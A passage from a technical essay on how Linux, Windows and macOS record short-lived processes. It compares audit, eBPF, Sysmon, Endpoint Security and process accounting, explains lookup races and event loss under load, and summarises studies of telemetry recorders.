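| `(echo on > settings.conf)` | 1 | 0 |

The second command starts the helper through `env`, a small utility that runs other programs. `env` tries to load the helper from each directory in turn and fails twice before it succeeds. Execsnoop prints one line for `env` and three identical lines for the helper, all with the same process number. Counting lines would therefore give three runs of the helper instead of one.

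In the third command, `echo` is built into the shell, so the shell writes the file itself without starting a new process. The slides *Process Auditing and Events with osquery* warn that such built-in commands produce no events, and any other tool that records only process starts would miss them too.

The fourth command differs only in its parentheses, which make the shell fork a copy of itself to run what is inside them. The copy has its own process ID, changes the file and exits without calling exec. Because there is no exec call, execsnoop prints nothing, even though this process made the change the investigator is asking about. An audit rule on execve would also miss it. The connector and an eBPF program attached to the fork point would both report it.

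Failed attempts are easier to handle. A tool can attach to a point that execution reaches only after an exec succeeds, or it can wait for the call to end and check the result. Audit does the second and marks failed attempts with `success=no`.

### Windows

Windows normally creates a process and loads its program in a single operation, so one creation record replaces separate fork and exec records. The kernel notifies drivers, which are programs that run inside the kernel. According to Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine*, a driver registers a function, and the kernel calls it after creating the new process's first thread but before that thread runs. The process starting the helper has to wait until the function returns, and the driver can stop the helper from starting. The kernel guarantees the details it passes only during the call, so the driver must copy any it needs later. When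 the helper exits, the kernel calls the function again, just before the helper's last thread disappears.

The kernel doesn't send these notifications for cloned processes, which copy an existing process much as fork does, but programs rarely create processes this way on Windows. Linux programs are a more common gap. Windows can run them directly in what Microsoft calls subsystem processes, but a driver is notified of these only if it registers through a newer function, available since 2017. Microsoft's *PsSetCreateProcessNotifyRoutineEx2 function (ntddk.h)* also describes a case in which a driver can receive an exit notification with no earlier creation notification, because something created a process and deleted it before giving it a thread. Such a process never ran any instructions, so it cannot have changed the file.

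Notifying a driver of a process start doesn't create a log entry. Windows can log process starts as event 4688 in the Security log, but an administrator has to turn this on. Microsoft's *Command line process auditing* lists a second setting, also off by default, that adds the command line to the event.

The sample event in Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created* shows why that second setting is important. In the sample, the Windows desktop program `explorer.exe`, process 3700, starts `rundll32.exe` as process 700, and the command-line field is empty. `rundll32.exe` runs code from whatever library file its arguments specify, so without them an investigator can't tell what it did.

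Sysmon, a free monitoring tool from Microsoft, records more. It writes event 1 when a process starts and event 5 when one ends. The table compares their fields, using EventSentry's *Event ID 1* and *Event ID 5* for the two Sysmon events.

| Field | Event 4688 | Sysmon event 1 | Sysmon event 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process number and program path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Command line | If turned on | Yes | No |
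| Parent's number and program path | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parent's command line | No | Yes | No |
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working directory | No | Yes | No |
| Hash of the program file | No | Yes | No |
| Exit code | No | No | No |

The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. An investigator can compare it with the hashes of known programs even if the helper's program file disappears after it has run. Events 1 and 5 also include an identifier that Sysmon doesn't reuse, so an investigator can match them and calculate how long the process ran, which for the helper would be about 40 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* mentions identifying short-lived processes as one use of event 5. Neither event includes the exit code, so the log would not show whether the helper had reported an error.

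Sysmon's driver loads early in the boot process, before the service that writes the log. According to *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024), the driver captures activity from that period, which is written to the log once the service starts. The log therefore includes many processes that started before the service did.

An administrator can set Sysmon filters that leave some process starts and exits unrecorded. One example from Russinovich and Garnier records the start of a program called `timeout.exe` only if its command line contains `100`. Under that filter, Sysmon would record no other process starts, including the helper's. Another of their examples turns off event 5, which records process exits, by using an include rule with no conditions. Sysmon then records only exits that match the rule, and none do, although the rule looks as if it would turn the event on. To interpret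 a missing record, an investigator needs to know which filters were in force at 12:00:20. Sysmon writes event 16 when its configuration changes, which helps to establish this.

Sysmon was a separate download for most of its history, but it now comes with Windows. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* describes it as an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, and Windows Latest's *Windows 11 KB5079473 released with features, direct download links for offline installers* (2026) reports that it reached Windows 11 with the March 2026 update. It is off by default. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026) explains that an administrator has to remove any downloaded copy, turn on the feature, and then run an installation command. Finding Sysmon's files on a current Windows machine is therefore not evidence that it was recording.

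### macOS

macOS provides a system called Endpoint Security for programs that monitor or protect the machine. A program subscribes to types of event, including exec, fork and exit, and Endpoint Security's kernel component sends it a message for each event. Programs need Apple's approval and administrative rights to use Endpoint Security.

Each message includes the time and a description of the process that acted, with its number, its parent's number, its user and the path of its program. A fork message adds a description of the child, an exec message adds the new program and its arguments, and an exit message adds the exit status, so a monitoring program doesn't have to look up these details before the process exits. The fourth command in the execsnoop example, where the shell copies itself and loads no program, would produce a fork message and an exit message but no exec message.

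Endpoint Security has two kinds of exec event. For an authorisation event, macOS holds up the new program until the monitoring program allows or refuses it. For a notification event, the new program carries on without waiting. A monitoring program receives only the event types it has subscribed to, and only for events that occur after it subscribes. It can also mute chosen processes to reduce the number of messages, but it then misses their events.

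Some tools still use OpenBSM, an older macOS audit system that the osquery slides describe as deprecated. According to osquery's documentation, OpenBSM's default settings don't record program execution or anything that root does. An administrator can select an event class that covers only execs, or one that covers execs, forks and exits. Recording the arguments passed to a program requires another setting.

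### Process accounting

Process accounting is much older than the other mechanisms. Operators of shared Unix machines used it to measure each user's processor time. Once an administrator turns it on, the kernel adds one record to a file each time a process ends.

The helper's record would include its name, user, process ID, parent process ID, start time, running time, processor time and exit code. On Linux, the name is limited to 15 characters, and the record includes neither the program's path nor its arguments. The start time is in whole seconds and the running time is in hundredths of a second, so an investigator would see that the helper started at 12:00:20 and ran for 0.04 seconds.

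Accounting covers processes that never call exec, and marks them with a flag. For `(echo on > settings.conf)`, the record would contain the shell's name and that flag. If a process loads several programs in turn, however, the record contains only the last one's name. The parent's number is also the one in effect when the process ends, so if the shell exited before the helper, the record would contain the number of the process that had adopted the helper, just as a late snapshot would.

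Each time the Linux monitor `atop` takes a snapshot, it also reads these accounting records and adds the processes that have ended since the previous snapshot. With snapshots at 12:00:00 and 12:01:00, `atop` would include the helper in its results for 12:01:00, although the helper had exited 40 seconds earlier. If accounting is off, `atop` misses the helper, as `top` does.

Accounting records a process only when it ends, so a crash leaves no record of any process still running, even one that had been running for weeks. The helper would be missing only if the crash came during the 40 milliseconds it ran. Accounting is therefore most reliable for brief processes and least reliable for long-lived ones, the reverse of polling. A crash can also destroy creation events that a collector hasn't yet saved to disk, but that risk ends once the collector saves them, however long the process runs.

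### Timing, content and blind spots

The last column assumes that recording is on and that every record reaches the log.

| Mechanism | When the kernel issues the record | Main content | Starts with no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit, rule on execve | At the end of the exec call, before the new program runs | Program, arguments, parent, user, original login, directory, result of the call | Forks without an exec; calls the rule doesn't cover, such as execveat or those from 32-bit programs; execs by processes older than auditing |
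| Process events connector | Before a forked child runs, after a successful exec, and during exit | Process numbers; exit code | None while a program is listening, but no record identifies the program |
| eBPF at the fork, exec and exit points | Before a forked child runs, after a successful exec, and during exit | Whatever the tool's author chooses to copy | Those that the tool's author filters out |
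| execsnoop (bpftrace version) | At the beginning of the exec call | Program name, arguments, process and parent numbers | Forks without an exec; the output can also include failed execs |
| Windows notification to drivers | After the first thread exists but before it runs, and again at exit | Details of the new process, which the driver must copy | Cloned processes; Linux subsystem processes, unless the driver uses the newer function |
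| Windows event 4688 | At process creation | Program, parent, user; command line if turned on | None, according to Microsoft |
| Sysmon events 1 and 5 | At process creation and exit | Program, command line, parent, user, directory, file hash | Those that the filters exclude |
| macOS Endpoint Security | At fork, exec and exit | Program, arguments, parent, user, exit status | Event types without a subscription; muted processes |
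| Process accounting | At exit | Short name, user, parent at exit, times, exit code | Processes still running, including those running when the machine crashes |

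## Details that disappear before they are read

A program listening to the process events connector has to look up the helper's details in `/proc/4101` after the exec notice arrives. If the helper exits before the lookup, the log has no path, arguments or user for it.

### A race against the helper's exit

Suppose process 4101 loads the helper 1 millisecond after the fork and exits 39 milliseconds later. The collector's lookup returns different results depending on when it runs.

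| Time after the fork | What happens | What a lookup finds from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The shell forks process 4101 | The shell's path and arguments |
| 1 ms | Process 4101 loads the helper | The helper's path, arguments, user and parent |
| 40 ms | The helper exits | Its short name, user and parent number, but no path or arguments |
| Moments later | The shell collects the exit status | Nothing |
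| Much later | Linux gives the number 4101 to another process | The other process's details |

A process's command-line arguments disappear before its `/proc` directory does. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_cmdline(5)*, the file that holds the command line reads as empty once the process is a zombie. A collector also reads the files in the directory one at a time, so it can get some of a process's details and miss the rest.

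For the helper, the collector's delay between the exec notice and the lookup has to stay below 39 milliseconds, which is easy on a quiet machine. *How fast is Procfs* measured 15 microseconds per process for reading two files. At that rate, about 2,600 other processes would have to be ahead of the helper in the queue to use up the time. For a process that lives 1 millisecond, about 67 would be enough. On a busy machine, the collector may also have to wait for a free processor before it can read anything. Brief processes often come in bursts, so the queue tends to be longest when the lookups are most urgent.

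The first Linux version of execsnoop had this problem because it read the arguments and the parent process ID from `/proc` only after receiving an exec event. Gregg warned in its manual page, *execsnoop*, that it could miss both for very short-lived processes. It printed `<?>` for missing arguments and `?` for a missing parent ID. These marks show that the lookup failed, whereas a blank field could also mean that the command had no arguments. Gregg wrote in 2014 that the lookups worked on many systems but not all, probably because `/proc` was sometimes too slow to read. He replaced this version with one that copies the arguments during the exec call.

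A collector may need a second late lookup to get details of the parent process. In *Parent process sometimes missing*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a user of the collector Auditbeat asked why some records lacked those details. The reply said the parent had probably exited before Auditbeat looked it up. This wouldn't affect the helper, whose parent is a shell that stays open, but it would affect a program that a script starts in the background just before ending.

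### Gaps in Microsoft Defender's timelines

The best measurement of late lookups comes from the developers of Microsoft Defender for Linux, a security product that builds a timeline of the processes on each machine. Garg, Vasudeva and Lakshmy A V presented *Extracting reliable data for short-lived processes using eBPF* at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, in February 2025. Garg manages the team that collects Defender's event data, according to FOSDEM's *Ankit Garg* (2025).

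The work began because security researchers complained of gaps in the timelines. Garg and colleagues give the example of a script that downloads and runs a program, which starts several long-running malicious processes and exits. If Defender reads `/proc` too late, an investigator can see the malicious processes but not the program that created them.

Their solution attaches eBPF programs to system calls such as fork, exec and exit. For exec, one program runs as the call begins and stores what it collects in a kernel table. Another runs as the call ends, adds the remaining details and puts the combined record in a ring buffer. Defender's collector then doesn't need to look up the process.

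The developers ran various short-lived commands and collected their details from both eBPF and `/proc`. They did this on an idle machine, on one running many PostgreSQL database queries in the background, and on one compiling OpenSSL, a large encryption library. The eBPF method was close to 100% reliable, and reading `/proc` was about 83% reliable.

The share of complete records may have been lower under the database load. In an automatic transcript of the talk, Garg says that close to 30% of the `/proc` results under that load had no data. The transcript is full of errors ("proc file system" appears as "profile system"), so this number is less certain than the 83% in the written abstract. The two numbers are compatible if 83% is the average of the three conditions. With 70% of the records complete under the database load, the other two conditions would average about 90%.

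Neither the abstract nor the talk gives the commands' lifetimes, the number of runs or the collector's delay, all of which matter for interpreting the 83%. That figure describes one collector and one set of commands, and it would be lower with a slower collector or briefer commands.

Garg also said that the collector polls its ring buffer about once a second. A collector that emptied its queue that often and then looked up each process in `/proc` would find the helper still running in about 4% of cases, no better than taking a snapshot every second. When the record already contains the details, a one-second wait does no harm as long as the buffer has room.

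### Copying details inside the kernel

The process number, parent number and user are easy to copy, but the path and the arguments take more work.

The kernel stores a program's path as separate entries for each file and directory, each with a name and a link to the directory above. To rebuild `/home/ana/bin/helper`, an eBPF program starts at the entry for `helper` and follows the links up through `bin` and `ana`, copying each name. If `/home` is on a separate disk, the links end at the top of that disk, and the program needs a second loop to get from there to the directory where the disk is mounted.

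To get the arguments, the eBPF program goes through a list of addresses in the process's own memory, one at a time, and copies the text at each address.

An eBPF program needs loops to collect the directories in a path and the arguments of a command. The kernel accepts the program only after checking that it is certain to finish, so the author has to set a maximum number of steps. A path deeper than the maximum loses its top directories, and a long command loses its last arguments. Gregg's replacement for the early execsnoop did not use eBPF, but it also had a limit, which was eight arguments by default. In his first example, the line for one command breaks off after the eighth argument. Such a limit rarely matters for a short command like `helper settings.conf`, but someone who knows the limit can hide a revealing argument by placing it after the eighth.

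Space is also limited. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) points out that an eBPF program has 512 bytes of working memory, while a Linux path can be 4,096 bytes long. A program can use space in one of the tables it shares with the collector, or send the path in pieces. The collector must then reassemble the pieces and detect any that are missing.

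Reading the arguments can also fail. Linux may have moved part of a process's memory to disk, and an eBPF program normally can't wait for the kernel to bring it back. In *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, an account of five years' work on a security product at the monitoring company Datadog, Fournier warns that such a read fails silently. It is also a security problem if the eBPF program and the kernel read an argument at different moments, because another thread can change it in between. The log will then contain a different argument from the one the new program received.

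Waiting until the kernel has made its own copy solves both problems, and Datadog does this when it can't avoid reading data from a process's memory. An exec call erases the process's previous memory before it finishes, so a monitor that waits must read the arguments from the new program's memory. That memory has a fresh copy by then, which the new program hasn't yet had a chance to alter.

Some of these limits are easing. *Advanced BPF profiling techniques* (Nakryiko, 2025), a talk by a Meta developer, covers recent kernel changes that let eBPF programs read a process's memory reliably. According to Fournier, Linux 5.2 also raised the maximum size of an eBPF program from 4,096 instructions to a million. But security products have to support older kernels for years, and Garg noted that Defender's method doesn't work on kernels before 4.18.

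Copying also delays the process. Walking up a very deep path can slow the machine noticeably, so Garg recommended limiting the depth and suggested leaving some details to `/proc`. That reduces work in the kernel, but those details can again disappear before they are read.

### Caches of process details

A collector can also save a process's details when the process starts and reuse them for later events. When the helper changes `settings.conf`, a tool that monitors files may receive only the path and the number 4101. If the tool has already stored "4101: helper" in a table, it can name the process even after the helper has exited. The table can also supply the name of a parent that has exited.

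fsmon's *Proc Connector Process Cache*, part of the source code of a tool that logs file changes, works this way. It listens to the process events connector, and at each exec notice it reads the program's short name and user from `/proc` and stores them. This makes the race easier to win, because the lookup starts at the exec instead of at the later file change, but it is still a late lookup. A comment in the code says that the process's directory must exist at that point. If the process has already gone, the code stores "unknown".

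The code also ignores fork and exit notices, so an old entry stays in the table until another exec with the same process ID replaces it. Suppose Linux later reuses 4101 for a copy of the shell that runs `(echo on > settings.conf)`. That process never calls exec, so the table still lists 4101 as "helper", and the tool could report that the helper changed the file.

A wrong name like this is worse than a blank, since nothing in the log suggests a problem. Fournier describes another cause, in which the collector misses an exec and the process keeps the details of the program it was running before. In the running example, the log would then attribute the change to `settings.conf` to the shell, as an investigator with only the two snapshots might. Events that arrive out of order can have the same effect, for example if the collector handles the file change before the exec.

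Datadog's collector checks for this by comparing the file the process is running with the one in its table. If they differ, it reads the process's details from `/proc` again. For a brief process, that check may come too late.

A table in the kernel usually has a maximum size as well. The one in Google's security agent for ChromeOS holds details of up to 65,536 processes. That is enough if the agent removes each entry when the process exits. If it never did, a machine like Gregg's search server, which started about 50 processes a second, would fill the table in 22 minutes. An ordinary table accepts no new entries once it is full. Linux has another kind that discards the least recently used entries to make room, but Fournier found that it can discard some before the table is full.

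Falco, an open-source security monitor, keeps its process table outside the kernel, adding processes when they start and removing them when they exit. According to its documentation, a missed start event can leave blanks in the records of everything the process does afterwards. Falco counts how often the table was full and how often a lookup failed, which gives administrators some idea of how reliable the records are.

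### Container names that arrive late

Copying more data from the kernel doesn't supply the name of the pod or container in which a command ran. Kubernetes assigns pod names, and the kernel doesn't use them. Falco gets pod and container names by querying the container runtime, the software that starts containers, and an event can arrive before the reply. If a runtime doesn't respond within ten seconds when Falco first connects, Falco by default ignores it for the rest of the run and has no names for any of its containers.

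A delay in looking up a container's name matters less if the container outlives the command, and containers often last much longer. If the record of a 40-millisecond command includes the container's identifier, the collector can add the name seconds later. But the name may be unavailable if the container has also ended and the runtime has deleted its details.

The Security Profiles Operator, a Kubernetes add-on, is a documented case of missing names and arguments. It can record what engineers do when they open a shell inside a running container. CNCF's *Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025) explains that the tool follows the machine's audit log and, for each entry, reads the command line and environment from `/proc`. The log entries don't include the arguments because they come from a filter on system calls, not from an audit rule on execve.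 The environment contains an identifier that links the command to the Kubernetes user who opened the session.

The documentation for OKD, a version of Kubernetes that includes the tool, warns that the `/proc` files may be gone before the tool reads them, in which case it uses details collected by eBPF. In one of the sample records, the command line is `touch /tmp/audittest/demo-file` but the program listed is `/bin/bash`, because the filter acts as the exec call begins, while the process is still a copy of the shell. Without the command line, the record would show only that a shell had started something.

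The eBPF details did not always arrive in time either. BhargaviGudi (2025), in *Fix race condition causing missing audit log entries for rapid commands*, reported the problem with quick sequences such as `touch test1 && touch test2 && touch test3`. Records had empty command lines, no link to the user, and no pod or container name. Only about 33% of rapid commands had complete records. The eBPF programs had collected the details, but the tool looked for them before reading them from the ring buffer, and its lookup in `/proc` came too late.

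The proposed fix looks for the eBPF details up to three times, waiting 10 milliseconds before the second attempt and 50 before the third. With the fix, every record in BhargaviGudi's manual tests was complete. The report doesn't give the number of commands tested, so "33%" could be just one command out of three.

A reviewer suspected that the missing container information was the real cause and asked whether retrying that lookup alone would be enough. BhargaviGudi tried it and found that it wasn't, because the process's `/proc` directory was gone by the time the tool retried. Another reviewer agreed with the diagnosis but objected to the waits, which could delay each incomplete record, and every record behind it, by up to 120 milliseconds. At that rate, 500 incomplete records would stop the tool for a minute.

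It is more dependable to learn a container's name when the container starts, before it runs any brief commands. Red Canary's *Release v1418* describes a commercial security sensor that used to read container information from `/proc` for each process and now tracks containers as they start and end. The old method was less reliable for short-lived processes. At first, the new method worked only for containers started by two common programs, `runc` and `crun`.

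Inspektor Gadget's *Leveraging OCI runtime annotations for Kubernetes tooling* (2023) describes a way to avoid the separate request. Container runtimes label each container as they create it. These labels can include the pod's name and identifier, which a monitoring tool can read as soon as it detects the new container. However, runtimes use different labels for the same information, and containerd, one of the most common, has included the pod's identifier only since version 1.6.11.

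## Events lost under load

Copying the helper's details inside the kernel guarantees that its record is complete when the kernel issues it, but the record then waits in a buffer of limited size before reaching the log. If the buffer is full when the helper starts, the log may contain no record of the helper.

### How a buffer fills

With eBPF, events wait in a ring buffer until the collector reads them. Linux audit has a similar queue in the kernel, where records wait for auditd. Either can fill up if records arrive faster than the collector handles them.

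Let λ be the number of records that arrive each second, μ the number that the collector can handle each second, and B the number that the buffer can hold. As long as λ stays below μ, the buffer is nearly empty. When λ is higher, the buffer gains λ − μ records a second, so an empty buffer fills in

B/(λ − μ) seconds

After that, λ records arrive each second but the collector makes room for only μ of them. The share of records lost is then

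1 − μ/λ

Suppose a software build produces 20,000 records a second, the collector handles 12,000 a second, and the buffer can hold 8,000. The buffer gains 8,000 records a second and is full after one second. From then on, 40% of the records never reach the log. A half-second burst would lose no records, because it would leave only 4,000 waiting in the buffer.

A larger buffer delays the loss but doesn't slow it once it starts. A buffer with room for 80,000 records would take 10 seconds to fill. If the build kept up the same pace for a minute, the log would lack 33% of the records instead of 39%. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave sysdig, a widely used recorder of system calls, 768 MB of buffer for each processor core, the most their machines could take without crashing. On 32 cores, it still lost 86% to 88% of events in a stress test.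 The test program also produced events 35% more slowly than it did with an 8 MB buffer.

The buffer also has to hold the records that arrive between the collector's reads. Microsoft Defender's collector reads its buffer about once a second, so at 20,000 records a second the buffer would need room for at least 20,000. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) give a sizing rule for their recorder, Nitro, which gathers records in a small buffer for each core before passing them to a shared buffer. On their machine, 36 cores could each pass on 32 KB every 200 milliseconds, or about 5.8 MB a second in total. The collector read the shared buffer once a second, so the buffer had to hold at least that much. The researchers chose 64 MB, and Nitro still lost up to 2.2% of its log data in stress tests.

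Even an overloaded event stream is far more likely than polling to catch the helper. If the stream loses 40% of its records, the helper's exec record still has a 60% chance of reaching the log, compared with a 1 in 1,500 chance of catching the helper by polling once a minute. Even if the stream lost 99% of its records, the chance would be 15 times as high as with polling.

These are averages, and losses often come in runs. Suppose the collector in the example reads 6,000 records at a time, twice a second. New records take 0.3 seconds to fill the space freed by each read, and any that arrive in the next 0.2 seconds are lost. The helper's entire 40-millisecond life can fall within that gap, in which case all three of its records are missing. If only one is missing, the log can be misleading.

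| Missing record | How the helper's activity looks in the log |
|---|---|
| Fork | Process 4101 loads the helper, with no record of its creation |
| Exec | The shell copies itself, and the copy exits 40 milliseconds later |
| Exit | The helper starts and may still be running |
| All three | Nothing happened |

Without the exec record, the helper looks exactly like the copied shell in `(echo on > settings.conf)`, so an investigator would have no reason to look for another program.

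### What happens when the buffer is full

The simplest policy is to drop records. *Influence of Logging Frameworks on Bind9* (2026), a study of logging in a DNS server, describes a buffer with three settings for what happens when it is full. The buffer can return an error to the program writing the new message, which will most likely drop that message. It can overwrite the oldest message. Or it can overwrite old messages only if the fastest reader has already read them, so that one slow reader doesn't hold up the rest.

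If the helper starts a burst of activity, dropping new records keeps the helper's record and loses what followed, while overwriting old ones does the opposite. Tools built on ftrace, Linux's built-in tracer, commonly overwrite. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which describes a recorder for Android phones, points out that this happens without warning when the program reading the records falls behind. Losing the record of a single network connection can then break the chain from a suspicious download to its destination.

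An eBPF program can't make a process wait until the buffer has room, as Trail of Bits points out, so recorders that use eBPF in the ordinary way have to drop events when the buffer is full. Linux audit can make the process wait. *auditctl(8)* lists kernel defaults of a 64-record queue and a 60-second wait. Elastic says the usual rules file raises the queue to 8,192 records. If one exec produces five records, the default queue holds about 12 execs and the larger one about 1,600.

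When the queue is full, the kernel pauses any process about to add a record, which gives auditd a chance to catch up, according to *audit_set_backlog_wait_time(3)*. Moore's kernel change, *audit*, gave each paused process its own timer so that they don't all wake at once and compete for the same space. It also exempts auditd from waiting, because auditd can't empty the queue while it is paused.

If the wait runs out, or an administrator has set it to zero, the kernel drops the record. Depending on a failure setting, it then does nothing more, prints a warning (the default), or halts the machine. Halting prevents any further activity from going unrecorded, but according to SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit*, the machine stops at once without saving the latest records to disk. The Bind9 study mentions a milder version of this policy, in which the server refuses a request it can't log.

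Making processes wait protects the log but can slow other work. Jiang and colleagues modified sysdig so that a process would pause whenever the buffer was full. They ran it on a machine with two web applications, each with a limit on processor use, and overloaded one of them. The other application lost up to 83.7% of its performance because the collector was using processor time outside either limit.

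The recorder NoDrop makes each process handle its own records. Every thread (a separate line of execution within a process) has its own buffer. When the buffer fills or the thread exits, the thread stops its normal work and runs the code that processes its records. A busy program therefore slows itself down instead of filling a buffer that other programs need. In its developers' tests, NoDrop lost no events, and applications ran on average 6.58% slower than on ordinary Linux.

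That average may not hold for brief processes. NoDrop has to load its processing code into each thread the first time the thread uses it, which Jiang and colleagues compare to an exec. They consider this overhead small because each thread incurs it only once. It is small for a web server that runs for weeks, but the helper would incur it on every run. Most of the applications they tested were servers or long computations, so the results don't show how much overhead NoDrop would add on a machine that starts thousands of brief processes.

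Overload can also be deliberate, so a loss rate measured during ordinary work is not an upper limit.

### Measured losses

Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested four recorders on a two-core laptop processor in *eAudit* (2024). One test was a script that ran `/bin/echo` repeatedly, which is close to a worst case of brief processes. The other was Postmark, a benchmark that creates, reads and deletes files as a mail server would. They chose simple tests because they needed to know in advance how many system calls each would make.

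CamFlow and ProvBPF, two research systems that record which processes affected which files, lost about 66% and 98% of the file events, respectively. Sekar and colleagues then inserted pauses into the tests to reduce the event rate, λ. The tests had to run about 3 times slower before Sysdig recorded everything. For CamFlow, they had to run 8 times slower with the echo script and 16 times slower with Postmark. CamFlow began to lose records when its collector's processor use reached 100%, which is good evidence that the collector's speed was the limit.

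However, the simple formula doesn't fit CamFlow's figures exactly. If the collector could keep up only at a sixteenth of normal speed, the formula predicts a 94% loss at full speed, but CamFlow's figure is 66%. CamFlow's buffers may explain some of the difference. At a random moment in the Postmark test, they held about 435,000 records, so they could absorb a large part of a short run.

Auditd lost no events, but the echo script took about 5 times as long and Postmark took about 8 times as long. Sekar and colleagues had tried every setting that affected performance and kept the best.

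Their own recorder, eAudit, uses eBPF and reduces the work per record. On their 12-core machine, placing a message in the shared ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the collector took 2.9. A recorder that did both for every system call would take 3.7 microseconds per call and could handle about 270,000 calls a second. eAudit instead gathers up to 100 records in a small buffer for each core, sends them as one message, and wakes the collector once every eight messages. This reduces the time to about 0.01 microseconds per record.

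It also makes the records smaller, at 17 bytes on average compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd. A 16 MB buffer can hold nearly a million records of 17 bytes but only about 20,000 of 850. In tests on all 12 cores, eAudit lost nothing, even at 17 million system calls a second, while sysdig lost over 95% in the worst case. Two other eBPF recorders, Tracee and Tetragon, lost about 90% of the Postmark events, while sysdig lost 60%.

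An attacker who takes control of the machine could erase records that are still being gathered in memory. eAudit therefore sends each exec record immediately by default. Fork and exit records can wait until about eight have accumulated, but for no more than about 16 milliseconds.

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues used a different load, with one process per core calling `write` repeatedly for 30 seconds. Sysdig lost 31% to 33% of events with one core and over 98% with 32. The formula predicts this if a single collector thread has a fixed μ while every extra core adds to λ. LTTng, another recorder, lost none with one core and 60% to 72% with 32. Linux audit lost nearly all events once the processes reached 1% of their top speed.

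This test involved very few process starts, but it still applies to the helper because these recorders put all kinds of events in the same buffers, so a flood of `write` records can leave no room for an exec record.

The most recent comparison is by Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*. They ran `echo` 50,000 times, wrote 50,000 files, and made 50,000 web connections, keeping each recorder's default settings. For each test they picked one type of event whose true number they knew, and calculated

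loss = (1 − n_traced/n_expected) × 100%

For the echo test, the event was the clone call that creates a process, and n_expected was 50,000. If a recorder's output contained 2,500 clone calls, the loss would be 95%.

eAudit was the only system that lost no events in any test. SPADE, a research system that gets its records from auditd, lost 91% to 99%. ConProv lost more than 97%, although it watches only nine points in the kernel. CamFlow lost 95% to 96% in the file and network tests but nothing in the echo test. Houssel and colleagues note that eAudit writes a plain stream of records, while the other systems build a graph of processes and files as they go. Building the graph takes extra work, which lowers μ.

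CamFlow's perfect score on `echo` is surprising, since Sekar and colleagues had to slow a similar test 8 times before CamFlow kept up. Houssel and colleagues used a 24-core machine, while Sekar and colleagues used a two-core laptop, so the collector probably had more processor time. Houssel and colleagues also counted clone calls rather than execs.

In an appendix, Houssel and colleagues report that general-purpose recorders, including sysdig, Tracee, Tetragon and LTTng, also produced large logs and lost a considerable share of their events. They attribute this to the wide range of system calls these tools record. They don't rank the tools against the research systems because people normally run them for short periods, such as while investigating a fault.

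eAudit's clean record has not held up everywhere. Zhao and colleagues ran its seven benchmarks 30 times each on a 36-core virtual machine, and eAudit lost up to 4.9% of its log data. On the echo script it lost 0.16%, or roughly one record in 600. That is still an excellent result, but a missing record can't prove that a process never ran, even with the best of these recorders.

### Why auditd's results disagree

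Auditd lost nothing in one study, while recorders that depend on the same kernel facility lost almost everything in others.

| Study | What was running | Load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | auditd | Repeated `echo`; file benchmark | None, but 5 and 8 times slower |
| Jiang and colleagues | Linux audit with its largest queue | Constant `write` calls | About 99% |
| Zhao and colleagues | QuickLog2, a modified version of audit | Repeated `echo` | 90% |
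| Houssel and colleagues | SPADE, reading from auditd | `echo`, files and web connections | 91–99% |

The waiting policy partly explains the difference. In Sekar and colleagues' test, a single script was producing the records, and pausing it brought λ down to μ. This kept the log complete but slowed the script. With no waiting, the same kernel queue drops records. Elastic's *Auditd Module* describes a collector that replaces auditd, and its sample status report shows a wait time of zero and 14,407 lost records. A setting like this would explain Jiang and colleagues' result, though other differences between the tests could have contributed.

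SPADE's result also depends on what happens after auditd. *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit* explains that SPADE receives records through a plugin attached to auditd's dispatcher, which passes records to other programs. The dispatcher has its own queue, which holds 1,200 records in SUSE's default settings. SPADE then has to parse the records and build its graph. Houssel and colleagues calculated their 91–99% loss rate from SPADE's final output, so it covers the whole chain rather than auditd alone, and a process missing from SPADE's graph may still be in auditd's file.

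The two studies' overheads are also hard to compare. SPADE increased processor time on the echo test by 13.4%, but a paused process uses no processor time. Sekar and colleagues' fivefold slowdown is in elapsed time, which includes pauses. Processes may therefore have been waiting under SPADE despite the lower figure.

Under heavy load, auditd can record every process start if the administrator lets the machine slow down. Setting the wait to zero to protect performance means accepting gaps in the log.

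### Recording only process starts and exits

Most of these tests are weak evidence about a recorder that logs only process starts and exits. Sekar and colleagues configured auditd and sysdig to log 80 system calls, including every read and write, and Zhao and colleagues' recorder logs 68. Both groups need these calls to trace how data moved between files and programs, but an investigator who only wants to know which processes ran needs far fewer.

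In Houssel and colleagues' echo test, eAudit produced about 4.1 million entries for 50,000 runs, or 82 per run. Recording only fork, exec and exit would produce three. A collector that handles 12,000 records a second could keep up with about 146 such processes a second at 82 entries each, or 4,000 at three each.

The busy machines that Gregg found would be easy to record at three records per process. The search server started about 50 processes a second, or 150 records a second. The health check ran 500 processes in 2.4 seconds, which would produce 1,500 records. Those records would fit in the example's 8,000-record buffer even if the collector read nothing until the check had finished.

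Recording only creation events also adds little processor time. Houssel and colleagues also tested small eBPF programs that recorded only the creation of processes, again with 50,000 runs of `echo`. These added 1.0% to 1.3% to processor time, depending on where in the kernel they attached the program. In the file test, recording only the creation of files added 7% to 9%.

Those process figures are for a program that runs when the creation call begins, before it's certain that the kernel will allow the call. For most types of eBPF program, checking the call's result required a second attachment, which raised the overhead to about 2%. One type runs after the other security checks and didn't need a second attachment, so its overhead stayed at 1.13%.

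A full record of process lives would take somewhat more time to collect, because the test programs didn't copy arguments or record execs or exits. They copied only the process, user and container IDs and the program's name. But the share of time spent on recording should be lower for programs that do more work than `echo`, which does almost nothing except start and exit. The test didn't measure how many events were lost.

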